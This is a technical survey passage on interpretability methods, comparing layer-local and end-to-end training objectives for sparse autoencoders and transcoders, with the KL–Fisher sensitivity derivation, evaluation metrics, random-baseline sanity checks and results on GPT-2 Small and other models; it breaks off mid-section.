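# Layer-local and end-to-end objectives in interpretability and oversight

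## The choice between matching a layer and matching the output

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it depends on tools that read a network's internal state, such as dictionaries that split the state into simpler parts, small substitutes for one piece of the network, and monitors that detect a particular concept. These tools can be fitted with a local objective, which requires them to reproduce the numbers the network computes at a single layer, or an end-to-end objective, which requires them to preserve or explain the network's final output.

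Local objectives take less compute because nothing after the chosen layer has to run, but they are only a proxy for what most people want. A layer's activations are interesting largely because of how the rest of the model uses them, and a tool can match a layer closely while misrepresenting the small part that affects the output.

### What a language model computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The model has a stack of layers, and for each token it holds a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs. The vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is small, and 2,304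 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Cross-entropy measures how well the model's probabilities predict the text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy gap is the rise in this loss when a researcher replaces an activation with a reconstruction of it. KL divergence compares the altered model's probabilities with the original model's. It is the sum over all tokens in the vocabulary of p log(p/q), where p is now a token's original probability and q its altered one, and it is zero only if the two distributions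 are identical. The gap can be zero when the KL divergence is not, because the altered model may give the correct token the same probability as before while changing the probabilities of other tokens.

Derivatives measure how changes inside the model affect its output. The gradient of an output number lists how fast that number changes as each coordinate of an activation changes. The Jacobian stacks the gradients of many output numbers into a matrix. Multiplying that matrix by a small change at one layer gives approximately the resulting change at a later layer.

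### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property that the model is hypothesized to represent and use, such as the text being in French. Researchers usually look for features as directions in activation space. A vector of 768 numbers has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but models seem to use more features than that. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, call this superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has neurons. The directions then have to overlap, which is tolerable if only a few features are present at once.

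A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned units, called latents, out of a very large stock. A latent may or may not correspond to a feature; that is something to check afterwards. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, sets out the standard version, which in slightly simplified notation is:

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

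x̂ = Dc + d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁

Here x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The encoder, W and b, computes how strongly each latent fires, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of D is one latent's direction, and the decoder adds up the columns of the latents that fired. The squared distance in the loss, averaged over tokens, is the reconstruction error, or MSE. The other term, the sparsity penalty, adds up the latents' strengths, and a larger λ drives more of them to zero. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest latents on each token. L0 is the average number of active latents. Braun and colleagues started their GPT-2 Small dictionaries with 46,080 latents, of which a few dozen might fire on a given token.

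With so few latents per token the reconstruction is never exact. The error has to go somewhere, and the objective decides where.

### The range of objectives

Between matching a layer and matching the output lies a range of intermediate targets.

- The standard SAE reconstructs the layer it reads. Training needs nothing but a store of activations from that layer.
- Some methods keep reconstruction error as the loss but bring in information about the output. The g-SAEs of *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) use gradients of the model's loss to choose which latents may fire. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, count error only along directions that, on average, carry through to the final layer.
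- An adjacent-layer objective looks one layer or one component ahead. A transcoder, for instance, takes a component's input and predicts its output through sparse latents.
- Braun and colleagues trained one kind of SAE on the output KL together with the reconstruction errors at all the layers after the one it reads.
- Their purely end-to-end SAE puts x̂ in place of x, runs the rest of the model with its weights frozen, and minimises the KL between the altered and original outputs, plus the sparsity penalty. Nothing in this loss requires x̂ to resemble x.

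Researchers face the same choice when they evaluate a replacement activation. They can measure its reconstruction error at that layer, or they can use activation patching, which inserts the replacement, reruns the model and measures the effect on the output.

### Two senses of "local"

"Local" also has a meaning in calculus that is easily confused with the layer-based one. A local approximation replaces a curve with its tangent, which is accurate near the point of contact and gets worse with distance. A gradient of the model's loss is local in this sense even when it passes through every layer, because it describes only small changes around one input. Reconstruction error involves a single layer but is exact for errors of any size. Running an altered model to the end and measuring the KL is not local in either sense, while a Jacobian from one layer to the next is local in both. A tangent-based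 prediction of an intervention's effect is usually called a first-order estimate, so "local objective" can be reserved for the layer-based meaning.

*Shaped SAEs* shows why the distinction matters in practice. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues computed the Jacobian from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B to the final layer, averaged it over 1,000 prompts, and kept the 1,536 directions with the largest gain. They called the other 768 quiet, but these directions still affect the model's output. Deleting them, with no SAE involved, recovered 95% of the model's performance at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20, on a scale where 0% means zeroing the whole activation and 100% means leaving it intact. On two probing benchmarks, the trimmed activations did about as well as the full ones or better, so the deletion hurt the model's own predictions but not the probes.

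The averaging probably explains some of this. The paper acknowledges that a direction with a small average gain may still matter in particular contexts. A direction can also strongly raise an output in one context and strongly lower it in another, so that the two effects cancel in the average. The averaged derivatives can therefore be wrong about a given input, even though they measure effects all the way to the final layer.

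### How an activation error reaches the output

For small errors, a formula relates the error at a layer to the resulting change in the output. Let e = x̂ − x be the error in an activation, z the original logits and p the original probabilities.

The later layers turn e into a change in the logits, δ. To first order, δ ≈ Je, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation.

The softmax turns δ into a change in the probabilities. Write A(z) for the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so that each token's log-probability is its logit minus A(z). Putting this into the definition of KL gives an exact expression:

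KL = A(z + δ) − A(z) − p·δ

The gradient of A is p, so the last term cancels the linear part of the difference before it. Only curvature is left. The matrix of second derivatives of A is F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, the Fisher matrix of the output distribution, and therefore KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ. Substituting δ ≈ Je gives the central relation:

KL ≈ ½ eᵀHe, where H = JᵀFJ

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this as a theorem about steering, which means adding a vector to an activation to bring out a concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) derives the same expression. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) credits the quadratic form for KL to Amari's 1998 work on natural gradients.

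The term δᵀFδ is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore leaves it unchanged, and changes to tokens the model considers very unlikely have little effect on it. The gradient of the KL is zero at e = 0, so a first-order estimate is useless there. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that reversing the two distributions in the KL gives the same quadratic term. An activation also affects predictions at later tokens, which can be included by summing the matrices JᵀFJ for each position.

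Plain MSE averages eᵀe, which is the same formula with H replaced by the identity matrix, up to the factor of one half. It therefore weights errors in all directions equally. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, call this an objective-metric mismatch and point out that errors along directions J sends to zero do not affect the output. They did not measure H in their experiments, but others have.

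H has been far from the identity in every measurement so far. Wang and colleagues computed it exactly on GPT-2 Small and found that its relative distance from the closest multiple of the identity was more than 97% at every layer they examined. Shafran and Geva estimated how many directions the output's sensitivity is effectively spread over, using the participation ratio (the squared sum of the eigenvalues over the sum of their squares). In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the median was between 23 and 47 directions, roughly 1% of the residual stream. The two results are closely related, because the relative distance to the nearest multiple of the identity is √(1 − r/n), where r is the participation ratio and n is the dimension. Any matrix with its weight on a few directions will therefore have a relative distance near 100%.

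Such figures give little indication of how much using the wrong matrix harms a given task. For steering, the harm is real but smaller than "97% away" might suggest. Wang and colleagues ran their steering method once with H and once with the identity, and compared the unwanted change in the output at equal change in the target concept. In the median case, the unwanted change with the identity was 1.3 times as large on GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times on Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times on Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models cover early and middle layers; at the deepest layers tested, the difference was no longer significant.

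The formula is reasonably accurate. Shafran and Geva pushed activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths and found that the predicted KL closely tracked the observed KL. The test does not guarantee the same accuracy for an SAE's errors, which are not random directions.

Training an SAE directly on eᵀHe is difficult because H depends on the activation, through both J and p, so no single reweighting of the MSE reproduces eᵀHe. The matrices are also large. Wang and colleagues note that assembling the Jacobian once for a model with 8 billion parameters takes thousands of passes. Multiplying H by a single vector takes far less compute, since it needs only one forward derivative and one backward pass. End-to-end training avoids the approximation by running the altered model and measuring the true KL, including everything the quadratic formula leaves out.

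### Two directions and room for one

Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, u and v, with mean zero along each. The variance along u is 9, but u has no effect on the output. The variance along v is 1, and v's sensitivity (its entry in H) is also 1. The dictionary can keep only one direction and sets the other to its mean.

| | Mean squared error | Approximate output KL |
|---|---|---|
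| Keep u, drop v | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keep v, drop u | 9 | 0 |

Training on MSE keeps u. The reconstruction then captures 90% of the variance and loses everything the output depended on. Training on KL keeps v, which leaves the output intact and 90% of the variance missing. (If the errors seem too large for a small-error formula, shrink both variances by the same factor; the choices stay the same.)

A model with a yes/no output normally has directions like u, on which the output does not depend at all. For such a model, H has the closed form p(1 − p)ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the single logit, which *Concept frustration* (2026) derives for a small network. Only the direction g affects the output, so every direction perpendicular to it behaves like u. The two objectives can also conflict when the output has some sensitivity to u. Dropping a direction increases MSE by its variance and KL by half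 its variance times its sensitivity, so the objectives disagree whenever v is more than nine times as sensitive as u. Adding the losses together does not by itself resolve the conflict, since with a loss of MSE + α·KL, the dictionary in the example switches from u to v only when α exceeds 16.

Braun and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 Small that had little functional importance. The local SAE represented it faithfully, but the SAE trained to match the output and later layers did not.

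Two reconstructions with the same MSE can preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this with two-dimensional examples that match in both squared error and sparsity, yet each preserves a readout that the other distorts. A readout here is a new linear probe fitted to the reconstruction. Deshpande studies what such a probe can recover, which is a different target from the model's own output. In the example above, u could hold the information a monitor needs, and a dictionary trained on KL would discard it.

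KL training has another weakness in the example. Since u does not affect the loss, the reconstruction can put any value there, including values the model never produces. In a real network, a large enough value would leave the region where the quadratic formula applies, and later layers might respond to it in ways they never respond to ordinary text. Braun and colleagues worried from the start that an end-to-end SAE could reproduce the output by sending the computation along a different route through the later layers. Karvonen gives the same reason for combining the losses, since KL alone allows several activation paths and MSE alone does not account for what matters to the prediction. A low KL does not establish mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the substitute to reach its answer by the same steps as the original model.

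## Checking what a locally trained dictionary leaves out

After training an SAE on reconstruction error alone, a researcher can test how well its reconstruction preserves the model's output. Some checks need only stored activations from one layer, others require rerunning the model, and the most demanding compare the SAE with one built from random parts. An SAE can do well on one check and badly on another.

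### Variance explained and the cross-entropy gap

Most evaluations start with variance explained, which puts reconstruction error on a relative scale:

variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

E is the average over tokens. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a dictionary that always returned the mean activation would score 0. Since this is a rescaled MSE, it has the same weakness. In the two-direction example, the SAE that destroyed the output explained 90% of the variance. Because the denominator is the total variance, a dictionary can also score high by capturing a few directions with very large variance, even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), one researcher's log, describes a related effect in the middle layers of increasingly large models. At fixed sparsity, growing activation variance raised the score while the reconstructions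 preserved the model's behaviour less well.

The cross-entropy gap tests the output directly. Its unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. A gap of g nats means that the model's typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean) has fallen by a factor of e^g. Many papers convert the gap into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

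L_zero is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. This raises the loss so much that the denominator is large and high percentages are easy to reach. Suppose the original loss is 2.5 nats, the loss with zeros is 12.5 and the loss with the SAE is 3. The SAE recovers 95% of the loss, but the typical probability of the correct token drops by 39%.

In 2024 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI expressed the damage in training compute instead. According to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), inserting their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. The figure is now mostly of historical interest, since it describes one SAE in one model. Conmy, a co-author of another 2024 SAE paper, objected that the measure takes a lot of compute, because it requires the losses of smaller models for comparison. He also noted that the damage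 depends on where the SAE is inserted. An SAE on a layer's attention component, which moves information between tokens, has little effect on the loss. One on the MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately, has more, and one on the residual stream has the most.

Newer public SAEs leave a gap too. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models around SAEs from its Gemma Scope collection, which closed 30% to 55% of the gap. The remaining gaps ranged from 0.01 to 0.17 nats, so the largest gap before fine-tuning must have been about 0.24 to 0.38 nats. A gap of that size lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 21% to 32%.

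The gap can even be negative: *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that inserting its reconstructions lowered the loss to about 0.2 nats below the original model's. The method uses the next token to select layers, which might have leaked the correct answer, but the effect was just as large when it used the model's own top prediction instead. A reconstruction that improves the model's predictions still changes them, so a test of preservation should count the change as an error, as KL divergence does.

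### Gurnee's test of the leftover error

A large gap may be due only to the size of the SAE's errors, in which case any error of that size would do as much damage. Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 Small in March 2024 by comparing each reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the true activation. He called the SAE's errors pathological because, in the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector did, measured by KL divergence.

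The sensitivity matrix H suggests a less alarming explanation. A random error of length ε, equally likely to point in any direction of an n-dimensional space, has a mean KL of about ε²·tr(H)/(2n), where tr(H) is the sum of H's diagonal entries. If the output is sensitive to only a few directions, most of that error lies in directions that hardly affect it. Suppose, as a simplification, that the output depends equally on 1% of the directions and not at all on the others. A random error then has on average 1% of its squared length in those directions, and an SAE error needs only 2.2% to 4.5% to reproduce Gurnee's ratios. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so a bias of that size toward the sensitive directions would not be surprising in SAE errors.

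In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reran the test with a more realistic baseline. They drew pairs of random vectors with the same covariance as real activations and used the difference within each pair as the error direction. An earlier baseline had used the difference between a random activation and the original one, which partly subtracts the original activation, and that subtraction is unusually damaging. At layer 6, the SAE errors did about as much damage as the random ones at nearly every sparsity. At other layers the match varied considerably, and they could not say why. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) is also evidence against a pathology. Pushing one activation towards another had almost the same effect as pushing it towards the SAE's reconstruction of the other, apart from a small systematic shift.

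Gurnee's result therefore seems to come mostly from the baseline. But matching the new baseline still means that the SAE's error disrupts what the output depends on no less than a random error with realistic statistics would.

### What the error contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked whether the error has structure. Using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error on it. The map predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. SAEs tend to make reconstructions slightly too short, but this explained only part of the predictability.

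The predictable part shrinks as dictionaries get wider, which suggests that it contains features the smaller dictionaries have not yet learned. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when L0 was fixed. Engels and colleagues argue that the two parts differ in kind, and they tested this by training new SAEs on each. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, so the argument depends more on how the two parts scale with dictionary width.

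Both parts affect the output, since adding either one back to the reconstruction recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size. A slower but more accurate encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. If the trend holds, widening a locally trained dictionary will never close the gap completely.

### Several dictionaries at once

Tracing a computation through a model takes dictionaries at several layers, and their errors build up. Chen and colleagues inserted public SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B and measured the total loss before any correction. The loss was 3.55 nats with three SAEs, at layers 10, 20 and 30, and 7.83 nats with seven, at every fourth layer from 4 to 28.

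Five SAEs, placed at every sixth layer from 6 to 30, did even worse than seven. Their loss of almost 10 nats is higher than that of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. Where the SAEs are placed evidently matters as well as how many there are, though these figures do not separate the two effects.

The small-error formula gives a rough estimate of how fast the damage should grow as SAEs are added. To first order, the logit changes caused by n SAEs add up. If these changes are equal in size, the KL is n times that of a single SAE when they are uncorrelated and n² times when they all point in the same direction. Each later SAE also receives activations distorted by the earlier ones, and it was not trained on such inputs. At losses of 8 or 10 nats, the errors are far too large for the formula to hold.

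### Error nodes

Research on circuits (the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour) often avoids this collapse by adding the SAE's errors back. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) writes each activation as x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε is what it missed, and treats both the latents and ε as parts of the model's computation. The sum is exact, so inserting any number of SAEs leaves the output unchanged. The method then estimates how much each latent and each ε, taken as a single unit, contributes to a behaviour, and keeps those above a threshold. An ε in such a circuit is called an error node.

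Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model, which had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". A feature circuit needed fewer than 100 nodes to account for most of the model's performance, whereas a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison favors the SAEs, because each error node is a whole vector that nobody has interpreted. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the activation variance. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance that any circuit could reach, as *RelP* (2025) confirmed with a different attribution method. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm. Much of a small feature circuit's accuracy may therefore come from its few error nodes, which contain everything the dictionary missed.

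*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes ε on the original input and then holds it fixed. This again reproduces the output exactly on that input, but it creates a problem for experiments that change the latents. The fixed ε still contains information about the original input that later layers can use, so a latent may look unimportant because the error supplies the same information. Marks and colleagues suggest that the share of the effect attributed to error nodes could serve as a measure of SAE quality, because that share was generally smaller in circuits built with better SAEs.

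### Structure in the data and structure in the computation

Another objection would apply even if the reconstruction were perfect. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that decomposing activations one layer at a time is likely to find the structure of the activations, which comes largely from the data, and may miss the structure of the model's computation.

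- A model's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats them as unrelated. An SAE would represent the curve, although no part of the model uses it.
- A small network computes x² with ten neurons. Later layers read only the one combination of the ten that gives the answer, and the activations alone give no sign of which combination that is.
- A model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will assign one to each combination, because then only one latent fires at a time. Separate latents for colour and shape would need two.

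The examples prove that the failure is possible but not that it is common. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) adds some evidence by deriving conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy, for instance that no latent fires only when another one is active. The conditions explain how the dictionary objective produces several odd behaviors of SAEs, including which features they leave in the error. Trained SAEs met the conditions on their training data but increasingly failed them on more distant data. A dictionary fitted to its dataset would behave this way, though the model may also compute differently on unfamiliar text.

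### SAEs trained on random transformers

A transformer with random weights is a sharper test because its activations have structure even though it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In some versions, they replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weights. In others, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) or used the weights from before training. A control kept the trained weights but received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

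Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE with automated interpretability. A language model describes the text that activates a latent, and the score measures how well the language model can use that description to recognise the tokens that activate the latent. Latents from trained and randomised models scored similarly, particularly at larger model sizes, and the control scored near chance. Reconstruction metrics were also broadly similar. The cross-entropy gap isn't useful for this comparison because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

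One possible explanation is that the embeddings are sparse combinations of some underlying variables, x = Dz. Multiplying by a random matrix W then gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sparse combination of the same variables, so structure in the language can pass through untrained layers. Heap and colleagues also found some support for a second explanation, that random networks make their inputs sparser.

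Latents in the randomised models tended to fire on one or a few tokens. One latent at layer 20 fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents were still easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average scores fail to show SAEs finding anything beyond what random models contain, not that SAEs find nothing more.

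A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* says that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers consider the results valid but partly explained by the scoring pipeline. This explanation fits the data, since a latent for a single token is easy to describe. The result may also depend on the domain. Heap and colleagues point to earlier work on chess, where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

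### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They first tested four SAE designs on synthetic activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

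They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at or near random values. One version froze the decoder directions, another froze the encoder weights, and a third kept each decoder direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The table gives results at layer 12 for the BatchTopK design, which fixes the average number of active latents.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
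|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how well the single best latent, or the best five, predict a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering other facts. The SAE with the nearly fixed decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

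Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the random baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure, and the headline comparison uses the best baseline for each one. In their significance tests, the trained SAEs were better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

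The nearly fixed decoder is also not entirely random. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a perpendicular component of length 0.6, so a latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature it started out unrelated to. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 cuts that component to about 0.31. Causal editing still scored 0.681 under this tighter limit, so something other than learned directions does seem to raise the score.

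The metrics may be part of the problem. At layer 19, every BatchTopK version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing, so that score barely distinguishes them. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite for SAEs, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its metrics and that the others are noisy. Averages can also hide problems, since Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that the latents responsible for the largest share of activation are systematically less interpretable than the rest. Reconstruction is a poor guide to whether the directions mean anything. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* studied SAEs trained with limited compute and found that reconstruction could look converged while the similarity between dictionaries from different runs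 stayed within 1.5% of the similarity between random ones.

### Which failures an end-to-end loss could cure

An end-to-end loss should help when the local loss fails because it ignores the output. In the x² example, nine of the ten directions have no effect on later layers, so a KL loss doesn't reward the SAE for representing them. The remaining error should also affect the output less for its size. Lee and Heimersheim found that the errors of end-to-end SAEs changed the output very little up to a length of about 50, but the effect rose steeply beyond that. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs also explained more of the model's performance than locally trained SAEs at the same L0.

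Compounding error is harder to fix. If training inserts one SAE at a time, no SAE receives activations that other SAEs have distorted, so a low KL for each one does not guarantee a low KL for all of them together. The loss has to be computed with all the SAEs inserted, as it was when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama around several SAEs at once.

Matching the output would not fix the coloured-shapes example. Latents for the four combinations and separate latents for colour and shape can both reconstruct the activations exactly, so the KL is zero either way, and the sparsity penalty still favours the combinations. Matching the output would not help with the synthetic features either, because that test has no later computation to match. TopK succeeded there where the other designs failed, although all were trained to reconstruct the same activations. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the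 difference to TopK's stricter sparsity constraint. Rare features would probably remain difficult too, because a KL averaged over the dataset gives little weight to a feature that seldom occurs, unless its effect on the output is large.

End-to-end measures also need random baselines. When Korznikov and colleagues inserted SAE reconstructions into the model, the SAE with the nearly fixed decoder matched fully trained ReLU SAEs on cross-entropy and KL, and sometimes beat them. A low KL also reveals little about individual latents. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along single latent directions and found that purely end-to-end latents changed the output less than local ones at a similar L0. They suspect that end-to-end training spreads the directions more evenly through the space, but caution that comparing at equal L0 may not be fair.

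## Training a dictionary against the model's output

Training a dictionary against the model's output is the most direct way to make it preserve what the output depends on. Braun and colleagues did this with two end-to-end losses and compared them with the ordinary local loss on GPT-2 Small. Dictionaries trained with either end-to-end loss used far fewer latents per token than locally trained ones to explain the model's predictions. But when the loss used only the output, the latents varied between training runs, and the activations in later layers no longer resembled the originals.

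### Three losses and their gradients

With x, x̂ and c as in the standard SAE, inserting x̂ at layer l changes the activation at each later layer k from aₖ to âₖ. The losses are:

- Local: ‖x̂ − x‖² + φ‖c‖₁
- Purely end-to-end: KL + φ‖c‖₁
- Downstream: KL + φ‖c‖₁ + β/(L − l) · Σₖ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖², with k running from l + 1 to L − 1

L is the number of layers, and φ and β are weights the researcher sets. Neither end-to-end loss includes the reconstruction error at layer l itself.

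Apart from the sparsity penalty, which acts directly on the latents, the SAE learns only through the gradient of the loss with respect to x̂. For the local loss this gradient is 2(x̂ − x), which points along the error and involves no part of the model. For the KL it is Jᵀ(q − p), where p and q are the original and altered probabilities and J is the Jacobian of the logits, taken at x̂. Backpropagation carries q − p through every later layer to the decoder and then the encoder. If J sends some direction to zero, the gradient has no component along it, so the output term never corrects errors in that direction. Each downstream term adds a gradient that starts at its own layer and passes back only through the layers between there and the SAE.

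The model's weights stay frozen, so the gradient passes through the later layers without changing them. If the model could adapt too, the dictionary would describe the adapted model. A researcher can also stop the gradient partway into the SAE. A fine-tuning experiment in *ScopeSAE* updates only the decoder, so training on the KL can change what each latent writes but not when it fires.

### Results on GPT-2 Small

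Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream before layers 2, 6 and 10, using 400,000 text samples of 1,024 tokens each and a range of sparsity penalties. They chose the architecture and most of the training settings to suit the local SAE and then reused them for the others, which, if anything, favors the local SAE. They examined three SAEs in more detail, all at layer 6 and with similar cross-entropy gaps.

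| Loss | L0 | Live latents | Cross-entropy gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Purely end-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The purely end-to-end SAE matched the local SAE's gap with 40% as many active latents per token. When the SAEs had equal numbers of active latents, between 50 and 300 per token, both end-to-end SAEs had less than 45% of the local SAE's gap. This advantage looks smaller near the end of the model. In layer 10 runs with roughly 60 to 75 active latents per token, the gap was 0.202 nats with the local loss, 0.131 with the purely end-to-end loss and 0.144 with the downstream loss. A local SAE at that layer still needed 163 active latents per token to reach 0.122 nats.

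Widening the local SAE's dictionary from 46,080 to 76,800 latents made no noticeable difference, and neither did doubling its training data. This suggests that the local SAE was not held back by a lack of compute, even though end-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long. The purely end-to-end SAE was still improving slowly at 800,000 samples.

The number of live latents, those that fire at least once in 500,000 tokens, is harder to interpret. At an equal gap, both end-to-end SAEs had fewer live latents than the local SAE, but at an L0 of about 40, the purely end-to-end SAE had 25,000 and the local SAE had 21,000. Braun and colleagues also found that SAEs with larger gradients during training kept fewer live latents, and that raising the learning rate lowered the count for any of the losses. The downstream SAE in the table had gradients about 27 times as large as the local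 SAE's, so its small dictionary may be partly due to gradient size rather than to what the loss measures.

They also looked for feature splitting, in which a dictionary uses many latents for fine variants of one feature. As a proxy, they used the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbor in the same dictionary. On average, it was 0.04 higher in the local SAE than in the downstream SAE, and 0.166 higher than in the purely end-to-end SAE. For example, the local SAE had separate latents for "by" in "led by", "stop by", "posted by" and "killed by", whereas the downstream SAE's latents fired on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. The downstream SAE split more in at least one place, where a cluster of latents for the token that marks the start of a new document held 48 from the downstream SAE and 2 from the local one.

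Downstream SAE latents were no less interpretable than local ones. Braun and colleagues ran automated interpretability on about 200 latents from each dictionary and found no difference between the two at similar L0. At similar gap, the downstream latents scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. But the local SAEs in that comparison had about twice as many active latents, so their lower scores could come from weaker sparsity rather than the objective. Purely end-to-end latents may be a little less interpretable. In *Features that Make a Difference*, three human raters rated them slightly less interpretable than ordinary TopK latents, without knowing which SAE each latent came from.

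### A different path through the later layers

The purely end-to-end SAE preserved the output, but its reconstruction errors were much larger than the local SAE's at every layer from 6 onwards. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that the computation may follow a different route from the original model's, as they had worried. For instance, it might use a transformation in a later layer that the original model uses for something else.

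Much of the error is in the length of the reconstructions. At layer 6, the purely end-to-end reconstructions had on average 31% of the length of the true activations, compared with 56% for the downstream SAE and 92% for the local one. These figures exclude the first position in the text, where GPT-2's activations are unusually large. GPT-2 can still function with shortened activations because each of its components normalizes the residual stream to a standard length before reading it. But later layers add their outputs to a stream that is now too short, so those outputs count for more than they should. Normalizing the activations before comparing them made the end-to-end SAEs look much better but didn't change the ranking.

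Even the remaining error does not prove that the computation changed, because squared error at layer 9, like squared error at layer 6, includes error in directions that the rest of the model doesn't use.

A better test is to change the conditions and see whether the substitute still works. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using transcoders instead of SAEs. They replaced all four MLPs in a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model at once and trained the transcoders on the output KL. In one version, every transcoder took the original model's activations as input, while in the other, each took activations that already contained the errors of the transcoders before it. A transcoder that reproduced its MLP's computation should do well in both versions.

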